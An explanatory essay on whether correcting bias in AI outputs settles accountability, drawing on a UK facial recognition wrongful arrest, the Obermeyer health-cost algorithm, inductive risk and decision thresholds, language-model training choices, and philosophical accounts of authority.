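# Bias correction and accountability for the outputs of AI systems

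## What accountability and bias mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems score job applicants, flag welfare claims for investigation, match faces against police records and answer questions on almost any subject. An output is anything such a system produces for a person or institution, such as a score, a flag, a ranking or a paragraph of text. Researchers, journalists and regulators have repeatedly found bias in these outputs, which roughly means that they go wrong in a pattern that disadvantages some group. The organisations behind the systems usually respond with bias correction (also called mitigation or debiasing), changing the data, the training or the outputs to reduce the bias. Accountability concerns who has to explain an output and answer for it, and to whom. People disagree about whether correcting bias also provides accountability, partly because each term has several meanings.

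### A wrong match

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at the Southampton home he shares with his parents, on suspicion of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. He had never been there. As Wilding and Booth reported in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, officers held him for close to ten hours and released him at two in the morning. Facial recognition software had matched footage of the burglar to a photograph of Choudhury in the Police National Database, where UK forces search about 19 million custody images. The man in the footage had no beard and looked to Choudhury about ten years younger. Choudhury assumed the reason for his arrest was racism. He learned about the software a week later, only because he had filed a complaint, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition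 policing*.

By then the bias was public, because in December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had released tests of the matching algorithm, which it buys from the German company Cognitec. At certain settings, the rate of false positives, or wrong matches, was 5.5% for Black faces and 4.0% for Asian faces, against 0.04% for white faces. The Home Office says a new system with an improved algorithm is under development. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian story, reports that in November 2026 police inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly.

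Thames Valley Police, the force that wanted Choudhury, conceded that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". An officer added that the matter did not need to be raised as wider learning for the organisation because the technology was already under strategic review. A spokesperson, however, attributed the arrest to the investigating officers' own visual assessment after the match. Even if the new algorithm worked perfectly, Choudhury could still ask who decided to arrest him and what they saw in the two pictures that made them think he was the man.

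### Accountability as a relation

The word accountability comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007), a Dutch scholar of public administration, traces it to 1085, when William I of England required property holders to provide a count of what they owned. Citizens now expect their rulers to account to them instead. Bovens thinks the term has become a dustbin for good intentions, and he proposes a narrow definition that an observer could check against the facts. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

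Many practices called accountability do not meet this definition. A press release does not, because nobody obliged the actor to issue it and nobody can question the actor about it. Publishing data gives a forum information it can use, but Bovens argues that transparency is not enough, since no particular forum has to scrutinise what is published. Consulting people before a decision is participation rather than accountability, which comes after the fact. Scholars have disagreed most about the consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require the possibility of a sanction, though not its use, because without it the actor is only supplying information. He prefers the milder word "consequences" so that the definition includes bodies such as ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress.

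The facial recognition affair shows that a correction can proceed without an account in this sense. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data in the UK, heard of it more than a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner Emily Keaney acknowledged that measures to address the bias were under way, but called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

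Bovens describes what passes between actor and forum. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman also includes the standard by which the forum judges. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), he writes that accountability involves one agent accounting to another for some state of affairs according to some norm. The questions are therefore who owes the account, to whom, for what, and by what standard. These questions can have several sets of answers for a single wrong match. Here, Cognitec is the developer (it built the system), the police force is the deployer (it uses the system to decide about people), and Choudhury is the affected person.

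| Who owes the account | To whom | For what | By what standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thames Valley Police | Choudhury | The arrest | The law on arrest, data protection and equality |
| Cognitec | The Home Office | The accuracy of the algorithm | The terms of the purchase |
| Police forces | The police inspectorate | The checks officers make before acting on a match | National guidance that a match is intelligence and not evidence |
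| The Home Office and police bodies | The ICO | The handling of people's faces as personal data | Data protection law |

Lechterman draws two conditions from this picture. The parties must broadly agree on how to fill the four places, and whoever owes the account must be able to give it. On his reading, an "accountability gap" is a systematic failure of either condition. A gap can arise because many people contribute to an AI system, because its workings are obscure, or because people disagree about right and wrong. Missing records can also cause one. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says that police do not log their use of retrospective facial recognition, which searches stored images after a crime. If so, a force might accept that it owes a suspect an explanation but have no record from which to give one.

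People also use "accountability" for different relationships. Lechterman uses the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between forensic and agent accountability. Forensic accountability looks back at a wrong. If someone makes an intolerable noise at night, for example, the neighbours want to know who did it and what that person will do about it. This requires no prior arrangement between them, because general moral and legal standards apply. Agent accountability arises when one party delegates a task to another and checks the work against agreed terms, as an employer does with an employee, whether or not anyone has been wronged.

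When people confuse agent accountability with forensic accountability, both sides of an argument can be right. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane found to be remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable to the people its decisions affect. The Bank's defenders were talking about agent accountability and its critics about forensic accountability. The same confusion can arise over AI suppliers, since Cognitec could satisfy the Home Office on every point of its contract without doing anything to help Choudhury.

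People who demand that AI companies be "more accountable" often use the word in another sense, to mean a virtue. An organisation has this virtue when it reliably welcomes scrutiny and corrects its failures. Lechterman notes that this is nearly the opposite of the forensic sense, in which being accountable for something is generally bad.

None of these relations supplies its own standard. Lechterman says that officials who faithfully carry out a genocidal regime's orders are highly accountable in many respects. He sees accountability mainly as a way to check compliance with principles that people have settled by other means. He gives it a larger role where principles are in dispute, because accounts help to expose problems and people can recognise a violation of basic human rights without a complete theory of justice.

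### Answerability, liability and responsibility

People often use "accountability" to mean only one of two parts of it, answerability or liability. Answerability means giving reasons to those entitled to ask for them, and liability means bearing legal or financial consequences. Choudhury seeks both, the first through his complaint and the second through a claim for damages. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*, the claim alleges false imprisonment and breaches of data protection law, the Equality Act 2010 and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. He could win damages without learning why the officers took him for the burglar, or get a full explanation from the police and be owed nothing.

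Philosophers disagree on how accountability relates to moral responsibility. On one prominent view, which Lechterman traces to Gary Watson, holding someone responsible differs from believing that they are responsible. For example, someone whose moral faculties have been blunted by years of psychological trauma may commit a crime with ill intent. They are responsible for it, but it may be unfair to blame or punish them in full, so they are not entirely accountable. On this view, accountability presupposes responsibility. Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote an early study of accountability for computers, argues that it need not. She holds that people can have to answer for technological artefacts without having done wrong, just as owners can for their pets and employers for their subordinates.

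Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders go further and hold the software itself accountable. They argue that it lacks the intentions that blame requires, but that people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. On this view, correcting biased software is a way of holding it to account. But correction meets at most the last element of Bovens's definition, the consequences. Retraining a face-matching algorithm does not make anyone justify their conduct, and an apology from the software would be of no use to Choudhury.

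### Senses of bias

*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) defines bias, in its most neutral sense, as a systematic deviation of an algorithm's output, performance or impact from some norm. The kind of bias depends on the norm. Statistical bias is a deviation from the data, moral bias from what is right, and legal bias from what the law requires.

Their running example is a model that a university trains on past students to predict who will succeed. In an illustration with invented numbers, 80% of white students and 60% of Black students have graduated, and racism within the university explains the gap. The model learns this pattern, and its predictions do not deviate systematically from the records, so it is statistically unbiased. But it is biased relative to the norm that racism should not determine a student's prospects. If somebody corrects the model to predict 80% for everyone,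 that may be a moral improvement, but the predictions for Black students will be 20 points above the record, which is a new statistical bias. In *The Technology of Outrage*, Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) make the general point that when the only available data reflect an unjust society, the most accurate model risks perpetuating the injustice, while the fairest risks being inaccurate because data on the world as it ought to be are lacking.

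Legal bias also depends on how a system is used. "Success" is too vague for a computer, so the university has to choose a target variable, a measurable quantity that stands in for success. Suppose it chooses first-year grades, and minority students face extra difficulties in their first year. If the university then allocates places or financial aid by predicted grade, it may create a disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Using second-year grades might have avoided this. But Fazelpour and Danks point out that the same code could benefit minority students if the university used it to decide which students to support.

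Some computer scientists reply that an algorithm cannot be biased. Pedro Domingos has written that machine-learning algorithms can no more be racist or sexist than the formula y = ax + b can. Bridewell and colleagues combine this claim with another slogan popular in the field, that people are algorithms, and derive the conclusion that people cannot be biased either. They trace this mistaken conclusion to the word "bias", which has several meanings. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that any learning method needs. For example, a method that can only draw straight lines will never fit the curve y = x², however much data it gets. Sampling bias is a flaw in the data, as when developers train a face recogniser only on light-skinned faces. Systemic bias is bias in society that the data reflect. A learning algorithm that has not yet been given any data may well be free of systemic bias, but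 the trained model that a police force or a university uses may not be. Bridewell and colleagues also observe that the claim that algorithms cannot be biased shifts responsibility for any bias onto the people who develop, validate and deploy the systems, so it is a poor defence of developers.

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases by where they come from, a division that the entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still draws on. Pre-existing bias, such as the university's record of racism, comes from social institutions and attitudes. Technical bias comes from choices and constraints in the design. Emergent bias appears in use, when the setting no longer fits what the designers had in mind. It would cover Fazelpour and Danks's example of a model that is unbiased at one university and biased at another.

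The origin of a bias matters because a correction aimed at one source can miss the others. Choudhury's photograph was in the police database only because officers had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Since his second arrest, the police have held two photographs of him. Past arrests determine whose faces the software can match, and a better algorithm does not change that. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO tells forces to test for bias arising from the make-up of their watchlists as well as from the technology's design and training data.

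### Identified, corrected, resolved

Does correcting an identified bias resolve accountability for a system's outputs? Nearly every word in the sentence needs a complement.

A bias counts as *identified* when someone has looked for it, using a chosen measure and chosen groups, and found it. Unidentified bias harms people too. Police have been able to search faces on the national database since 2014, and earlier versions of the system had similar problems, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, and nobody knows how many people they questioned after a false match. A test that compares ethnic groups would also miss bias against, for instance, people with facial scars. Even a well-measured error rate does not show who was hurt by the errors. In December 2025,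 the month before Choudhury's arrest, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners knew of no individual case of harm and attributed that more to luck than design.

Whether a bias has been corrected also depends on the standard used. Face-matching software scores each comparison and returns the candidates that score above a threshold, so a higher threshold reduces false matches but also loses some true ones. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy across forces, once ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later, Liberty Investigates found from the council's documents. The higher threshold was a correction by the standard of equal error rates, but it made the system worse at producing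 investigative leads. Officials later relied on human checks instead of changing the algorithm. According to a government statement in *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the police reissued training and guidance so that these checks would keep the bias out of investigations. The inspectors who reported in November 2026 found that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence.

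Whether correction resolves accountability depends on which of the four places in the relation is meant. Perhaps it does, because all that anyone could reasonably demand was a system that meets the standard. Someone who thinks accountability is a claim that arises from a wrong will more likely say that correction only settles what is owed from now on, so the people the old system harmed are still owed reasons, and possibly money. Correction may also satisfy one forum but not another, as when the buyer is content but the regulator and the affected person have heard nothing.

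A different answer ties accountability to the use of power, whether or not the system is at fault. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* quotes Neil Basu, a former head of UK counter-terrorism policing, as saying that live facial recognition, which scans crowds in real time, "was, but no longer is, discriminatory", and that it would still require legal safeguards and oversight. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office later promised an independent watchdog for police use of such tools.

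On the remaining answer, correcting bias creates more decisions to account for. Someone chose which groups to compare, which measure to use and how much error to accept. In the case of the police threshold, someone also decided to undo the correction after a month. The people affected by these decisions can ask for the reasons.

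## How choices in construction shape what a system says

The people who build a system start making decisions of this kind long before anyone tests it for bias. Fazelpour and Danks argue that an algorithm can be biased because developers always tune it to do well by some measure, so it favours whatever counts as doing well. They follow the construction of a model step by step, using their example of the university that predicts student success.

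### The task and the target

First, somebody has to turn a problem into a task for a computer. The university might ask which students are at risk of low grades. This assumes that the trouble lies with individual students, and the output, a list of names, leads to help for individuals, such as tutoring. It leaves out aims that concern the student body as a whole, such as diversity. Fazelpour and Danks call the resulting distortion omitted payoff bias. Courts do something similar when they use predictions of reoffending in sentencing. Silk (2022), in *Correcting Bias in A.I*, relays the writer Cathy O'Neil's objection that such tools rest on the unquestioned assumption that locking up "high-risk" prisoners for longer makes society safer. Making the predictions more accurate would not test that assumption.

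The next choice is the target variable. Success could mean grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of a graduate's employer or salary. If the university picks salary, it in effect treats a graduate who goes into banking as more successful than one who goes into nursing, and the model will rank students accordingly. In politics, people with different values can sometimes agree on a policy because it serves all their ends. Fazelpour and Danks point out that such agreement is rarely possible for algorithms, since even small differences in values lead to different objectives and therefore different models.

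### Predicting cost instead of illness

One health-care algorithm shows how much can depend on the target variable. US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, the organisations use commercial software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

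Outsiders can rarely examine such software. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) could do so in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* because they had records from a large academic hospital that included a widely used algorithm's inputs, its scores and what later happened to the patients. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, using data from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

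At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. Around the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Yet the algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and it did this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

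Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of spending made Black patients look healthier than they were. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other obstacles that could explain the gap, including transport, childcare, the demands of a job, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

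Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. To estimate what the share would have been without the bias, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the line with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share rose to 46.5%. This simulation relied on how ill the patients turned out to be, which a real system has to predict. The researchers therefore trained three new models on the hospital's data, without race, that differed only in their target variable. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

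| Target variable | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs that the top 3% account for | Share of all active chronic conditions that the top 3% account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three targets would have looked like sensible measures of who would benefit, and the models' accuracy differed by only a few percentage points. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last. The doctors who considered the referred patients did little to correct the original algorithm's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same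 score bands would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried to fix this together. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and of cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the study appeared, the manufacturer had not yet put the change into its product, and the researchers were working with it, unpaid, on a better predictor for a future version.

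### Data, labels and inputs

Whoever collects the data decides whose experience the model can learn from. Suppose the university measures students' needs with a survey handed out at the counselling service. Students who never go there will be missing, and the model will probably work worse for them. The university has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the students it reached are like the ones it missed. Some gaps are harder to fill, such as the missing grades of applicants the university rejected. The model learns only from people whom past admissions officers admitted.

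Developers then need labels, the answers they treat as correct when they train and test the model. They call these the ground truth, but the labels may be somebody's opinion. If the measure of students' success includes lecturers' informal assessments, the model learns to predict what lecturers think of students, including any prejudice they hold.

Experts also have to decide what to do with doubtful cases. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) discusses a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists later re-examined the same slides of rat liver at least twice and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, at the paper industry's request, seven pathologists reviewed the slides and settled disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules afterwards. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless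 will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, making dioxin look safer than it is. Calling them all cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous, and industry may pay for unnecessary regulation. People who label scans to train a diagnostic model face the same choice, and the model will tend to reproduce how they label borderline cases.

Choosing inputs involves assumptions about what counts as evidence, and often about what it is fair to hold against someone. Silk's example is prior contact with the police, a seemingly reasonable predictor of reoffending. Because American police have disproportionately stopped Black and brown people, including many who had done nothing wrong, a model that uses this input will rate them as riskier. As the health algorithm showed, removing race from the data does not solve the problem, because other inputs, such as a home address, carry much of the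 same information. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, observe that most data are biased in some way, so someone has to decide which inputs to keep, since removing every tainted one might leave nothing.

### Objectives and thresholds

During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the model to do as well as possible on a measure called the objective. Suppose that 50 of the university's 1,000 students need help. A model that predicts nobody needs help is right 95% of the time, so accuracy alone is a poor objective. The developers could penalise the model more heavily for missing students who need help, but then it would also flag more students who don't. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that a credit model might likewise meet its objective of maximising a lender's overall profit while refusing creditworthy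 minority applicants, because its training data reflect redlining, the historical practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. According to Fazelpour and Danks, developers often leave the choice of objective to the client who ordered the model.

Many models produce a probability, and someone must decide how high it has to be before anything happens. Take a welfare agency that scores claims for fraud, and let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Flagging an honest claim, a false positive, has a cost c_FP. Missing a fraudulent one, a false negative, has a cost c_FN. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the agency flags the claim, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP, since the claim is honest with probability 1 − p. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper option when

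p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP, which is the same as p > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Suppose 100 claimants each have an estimated fraud probability of 0.3, and the estimate is unbiased, so that 30 of them have committed fraud. At a threshold of 0.5, the agency investigates none of them and misses 30 frauds, while at 0.2 it investigates all 100, including 70 who are honest. Improving the estimate would not settle which threshold is preferable. The two errors also harm different people. The agency loses money when it misses a fraud, but an honest claimant bears much of the burden of a needless investigation, so it matters who decides how bad each error is relative to the other.

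A proposal for allocating kidneys from deceased donors, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), derives the same rule. The decision is whether a kidney should stay in the usual sequence of offers to patients or go outside it. Wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence is given a weight of 1, and wrongly taking it out a weight of β, so a kidney should stay when the probability that it belongs there is at least 1/(1 + β). The researchers try seven values of β from 0.1 to 9, which lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.10. In one set of results they use β = 0.5, so a kidney stays only if the probability is at least two thirds. At a probability of 0.6 it would leave the sequence, though it would have stayed if the two errors had been weighted equally.

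### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science were arguing about thresholds long before developers had to set them for AI systems. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that value judgements are part of scientific method. Many philosophers at the time accepted that values influence which problems scientists study, and that scientists have prejudices, but thought that neither belonged to the method itself. Rudner's argument is that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, and since evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. This depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We want a lot of evidence before we accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, but we need less to accept that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

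Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas argues that scientists run this risk throughout their work. The pathologists ran it when they classified borderline slides, and researchers run it when they decide how large a difference between two groups of rats must be to count as an effect. Scientists also run it when they choose background assumptions. Some countries assumed that dioxin has no effect below a certain dose and set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries such as the US, which assumed that no dose is safe. The public suffers if the first assumption is wrong, and industry pays for unnecessary regulation if the second is.

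Douglas gives values only an indirect role. They help decide which errors to risk, but wanting dioxin to be safe is not evidence that it is. Values also matter little when the chance of error is tiny, or when a mistake would affect nothing outside the research. Few AI systems that make decisions about people would meet either condition. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) applies the argument to models that sort cases into two classes, such as patients with and without cancer, and holds that building one involves minimising the inductive risk of its intended uses.

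The best-known reply came from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who agreed in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. If a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for active virus, a doctor may want to use it on children and a vet on pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single verdict suits both. The scientist should instead tell them both how probable it is that the batch is safe, and let each decide.

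For AI, this suggests that the developer should supply a probability and the deployer should choose the threshold. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) contains test cases that follow a similar principle. In one, a language model reads about a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses and must choose whether to intervene. The case specifies how bad it would be to miss a student who drops out, but not how bad it would be to intervene unnecessarily. The correct response is to report a probability, point out the missing information and make no decision.

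Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, and that it does not resemble science as we know it, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws with no indication of how well confirmed they are.

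For AI systems, Jeffrey's reply works fairly well for the threshold but not for the choices made before it. A hospital using the cost-based health score could raise or lower the threshold, but the patients would stay in the same order. The philosopher Ernan McMullin also wanted to leave the consequences of error to the people who apply the science, and Douglas similarly objects that they cannot weigh risks that scientists took earlier and never told them about.

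Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that Rudner's critics had a point but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. These scientists have to communicate their findings in some form, and for practical reasons cannot do so without value judgements. A conclusion can also have consequences when no particular decision depends on it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a research challenge in which models poorly predicted how people's lives would turn out. If researchers wrongly infer that such outcomes are unpredictable, governments may pass up useful tools. The opposite mistake could lead governments to waste public money on tools that do not work and harm the people they were meant to help.

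*Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (Uygun Tunc and Tunc, 2025) defends thresholds for accepting scientific claims that do not depend on social values. Opponents say that any such threshold would be arbitrary. The paper responds that this is an old problem for anyone who thinks we can have knowledge without certainty, and that social values do not solve it. This is a fair point, because the formula above sets a threshold from how much worse one error is than the other, but it cannot show that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm rather than three. However, the paper's argument is about accepting claims, and a welfare agency that flags someone is taking an action. An honest claimant has to go through the investigation however the agency chose its threshold.

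Data never determine a single conclusion, and some philosophers infer from this that learning algorithms must contain social or moral values. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, finds some of these arguments too quick, because an algorithm can be designed for reasons that concern only the pursuit of truth. Sterkenburg adds that putting those reasons into practice brings in other value judgements as well.

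### Presenting the result

Jeffrey's division of labour also requires that the deployer sees the probability and knows what it refers to. Someone decides whether the screen shows "0.21" or "high risk". The words are quicker to read, but they hide the threshold, and a claimant at 0.21 looks the same as one at 0.95. The name of the score can mislead too. In one of Fazelpour and Danks's examples, users of a university's model care about low grades, but its developers trained it to find students likely to drop out. If the screen only mentions "student success", users can't see the difference.

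Users may also mistake a prediction for advice. Taking advanced classes might predict success, but the university would be foolish to move all its remedial students into them. A developer who presents the inputs as "factors in success" makes this misreading more likely.

### Language models

The output of a language model is usually text rather than a score, but its construction involves similar choices. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. They choose what to include and filter out what they consider bad. Developers who filter for prose resembling an encyclopaedia assume that good writing looks like this, and their model will be trained on less dialect. A filter that drops every page containing a sexual word will remove a lot of pornography, but also sex education and some gay people's accounts of their lives. The model is then likely to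 learn less about these subjects.

Developers then usually pay people to compare answers using written guidelines. Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Guidelines that put helpfulness first will lead raters to prefer an answer that gives a number, while more cautious guidelines will lead them to prefer one that sends the user to a doctor. The number could help a worried parent and harm someone who is suicidal. This is the threshold problem again, except that the guidelines usually express in words how much worse one error is than the other.

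In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, the developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores reflects how often raters prefer one answer to the other. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. They also choose the strength of that penalty, λ. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, and the model originally gave each half of the time. In the standard version of the method, if training works perfectly, the odds of A over B become (70/30)^(1/λ). With λ = 1, the model gives answer A 70% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so users will almost never see answer B, even though 30% of raters preferred it.

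Finally, the developer or the deployer can write instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A shop might instruct its chatbot to recommend the shop's own products. One company might tell a model to avoid giving opinions on abortion, and another might tell it to summarise the main positions. Both companies may consider their instructions neutral, but their users will get different answers to the same question. Some developers publish general rules for how a model should behave, but users often cannot see the instructions for a particular chatbot.

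### Errors and decisions

Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that algorithmic models are the product of fallible creators, who may overlook discrimination in their data or make mistakes. She calls these "errors of omission" and describes them as innocent by nature. Some of the choices above fit this description. The university wanted to know what its students needed but surveyed only those who visited the counselling service. A developer might mislabel a scan by accident, or release a model that outputs 0.3 when the true frequency is 0.5. In these cases, evidence can show that the makers failed by a standard they accept. They can correct the error without first settling a dispute about values.

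More evidence would not settle other choices. People can know all the facts about graduates and still disagree about what counts as success. The same goes for whether a police stop should count against someone, how much worse it is to miss a fraud than to investigate an honest claimant, and whether a chatbot should state the dangerous dose. Such a choice may be foolish or unjust, and the facts can count heavily against it. But changing it means making another choice of the same type, and whoever makes such a choice owes reasons to the people it affects.

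The same choice can be an error or a deliberate decision, depending on what the system is for. The health algorithm's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs. By that standard, using cost as the target variable was an error, and Obermeyer and colleagues could measure its size. But they also call the manufacturer's choice reasonable, since the programmes exist partly to save money and the industry routinely judged such algorithms by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that openly ran its programme to save money could have defended the same target as a decision, but it would then have had to explain to Black patients why healthier white patients were ahead of them. The repaired version's index still includes cost, so someone had to decide how much weight to give cost relative to health.

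## Why people treat outputs as authoritative

An output affects people only when someone believes it or acts on it. Officers arrested Choudhury despite having two pictures to compare and national guidance that a match was only intelligence. People sometimes have good reasons to follow an output, but they also follow outputs whose reliability they cannot judge.

### Believing and obeying

An epistemic authority, such as a good weather forecaster, gives people a reason to believe something but leaves them free to decide what to do about it. A practical authority gives people a reason to do something by telling them to do it. When a traffic officer orders drivers to turn back, they should turn back even if they think the road ahead is clear.

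An AI output can have practical or epistemic authority. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically identified patients for its care programme if they had the highest risk scores. This rule gave those scores practical authority, because it applied whether or not anyone believed them. A somewhat lower score only prompted a doctor to consider the patient for the programme. A facial recognition match is meant to have no practical authority and only limited epistemic authority.

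People may also treat something as an authority when it doesn't deserve to be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a state as a *de facto* authority when people generally obey it because many of them think it has authority in the normative sense. That belief may be wrong, and people may make the same mistake about software.

The most influential account of when authority is justified is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception, which *The Problem of Authority* revises and defends. On this account, an authority has to serve the people subject to it. Its directives should rest on reasons that already apply to them, and following the directives should help them act on those reasons better than their own judgement would. If so, the directive replaces their judgement instead of being one more consideration. Two people who take a quarrel to an arbitrator gain nothing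 if each obeys the ruling only when he agrees with it. Raz also limits authority to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself, so an algorithm would have no authority over whom people marry even if it might pick better spouses than they do.

This test can give different results for the same system, depending on who uses it and for what. Because the police's face-matching algorithm made far more false matches for Black faces than for white ones at some settings, an officer might be right to rely on it for one suspect but not for the next. A single accuracy figure for everyone would hide this. Raz's account also requires that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises the account over this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. For the police, the condition was hard to meet until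 the Home Office published its tests of the algorithm.

### Whether a machine can be an authority

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea from action to belief. In her view, someone who recognises an epistemic authority should let the authority's testimony replace their own evidence. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) recounts criticism of this position. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), by Benjamin Lange, considers the same view applied to AI systems, called "AI preemptionism". Lange prefers a total-evidence view, in which users weigh an output alongside their other reasons, including what they know themselves.

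Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of scans and a system about 90%, every answer is yes or no, and their mistakes are independent. Then both are right 63% of the time, only the system 27%, only the doctor 7%, and neither 3%. When they disagree, the doctor should go with the system on both the preemptionist and total-evidence views, but the views differ on how confident she should be. A preemptionist would be 90% confident in every answer. On the total-evidence view, she should be about 95% confident when they agree (63 cases in 66) and 79% confident when they disagree (27 in 34), which may be low enough to order another scan. She also has to keep forming her own opinion, which preserves her skill and gives her some chance of noticing when the system has gone wrong.

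Some philosophers deny that an AI system can be an epistemic authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that high predictive accuracy doesn't establish expertise, because expertise requires understanding. Rico Hauswald would revise the standard view of epistemic authority so that it can include language models. Mizrahi (2025) argues against him in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, while Lange takes Hauswald's side. He thinks that if some AI systems plainly serve as authorities already, we should abandon any account of authority that requires beliefs.

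A thermometer is worth trusting even though it understands nothing, so reliability seems to be enough to justify some deference. Understanding matters more in unusual cases. A human specialist can often tell that a patient falls outside her competence, and will say so, whereas a system may give a confident answer with no sign that anything is wrong. People who defer to a specialist can also ask her for reasons. If a caseworker defers to a score that nobody in the office can explain, the claimant gets no reasons for the decision, even if the caseworker was right to trust the score.

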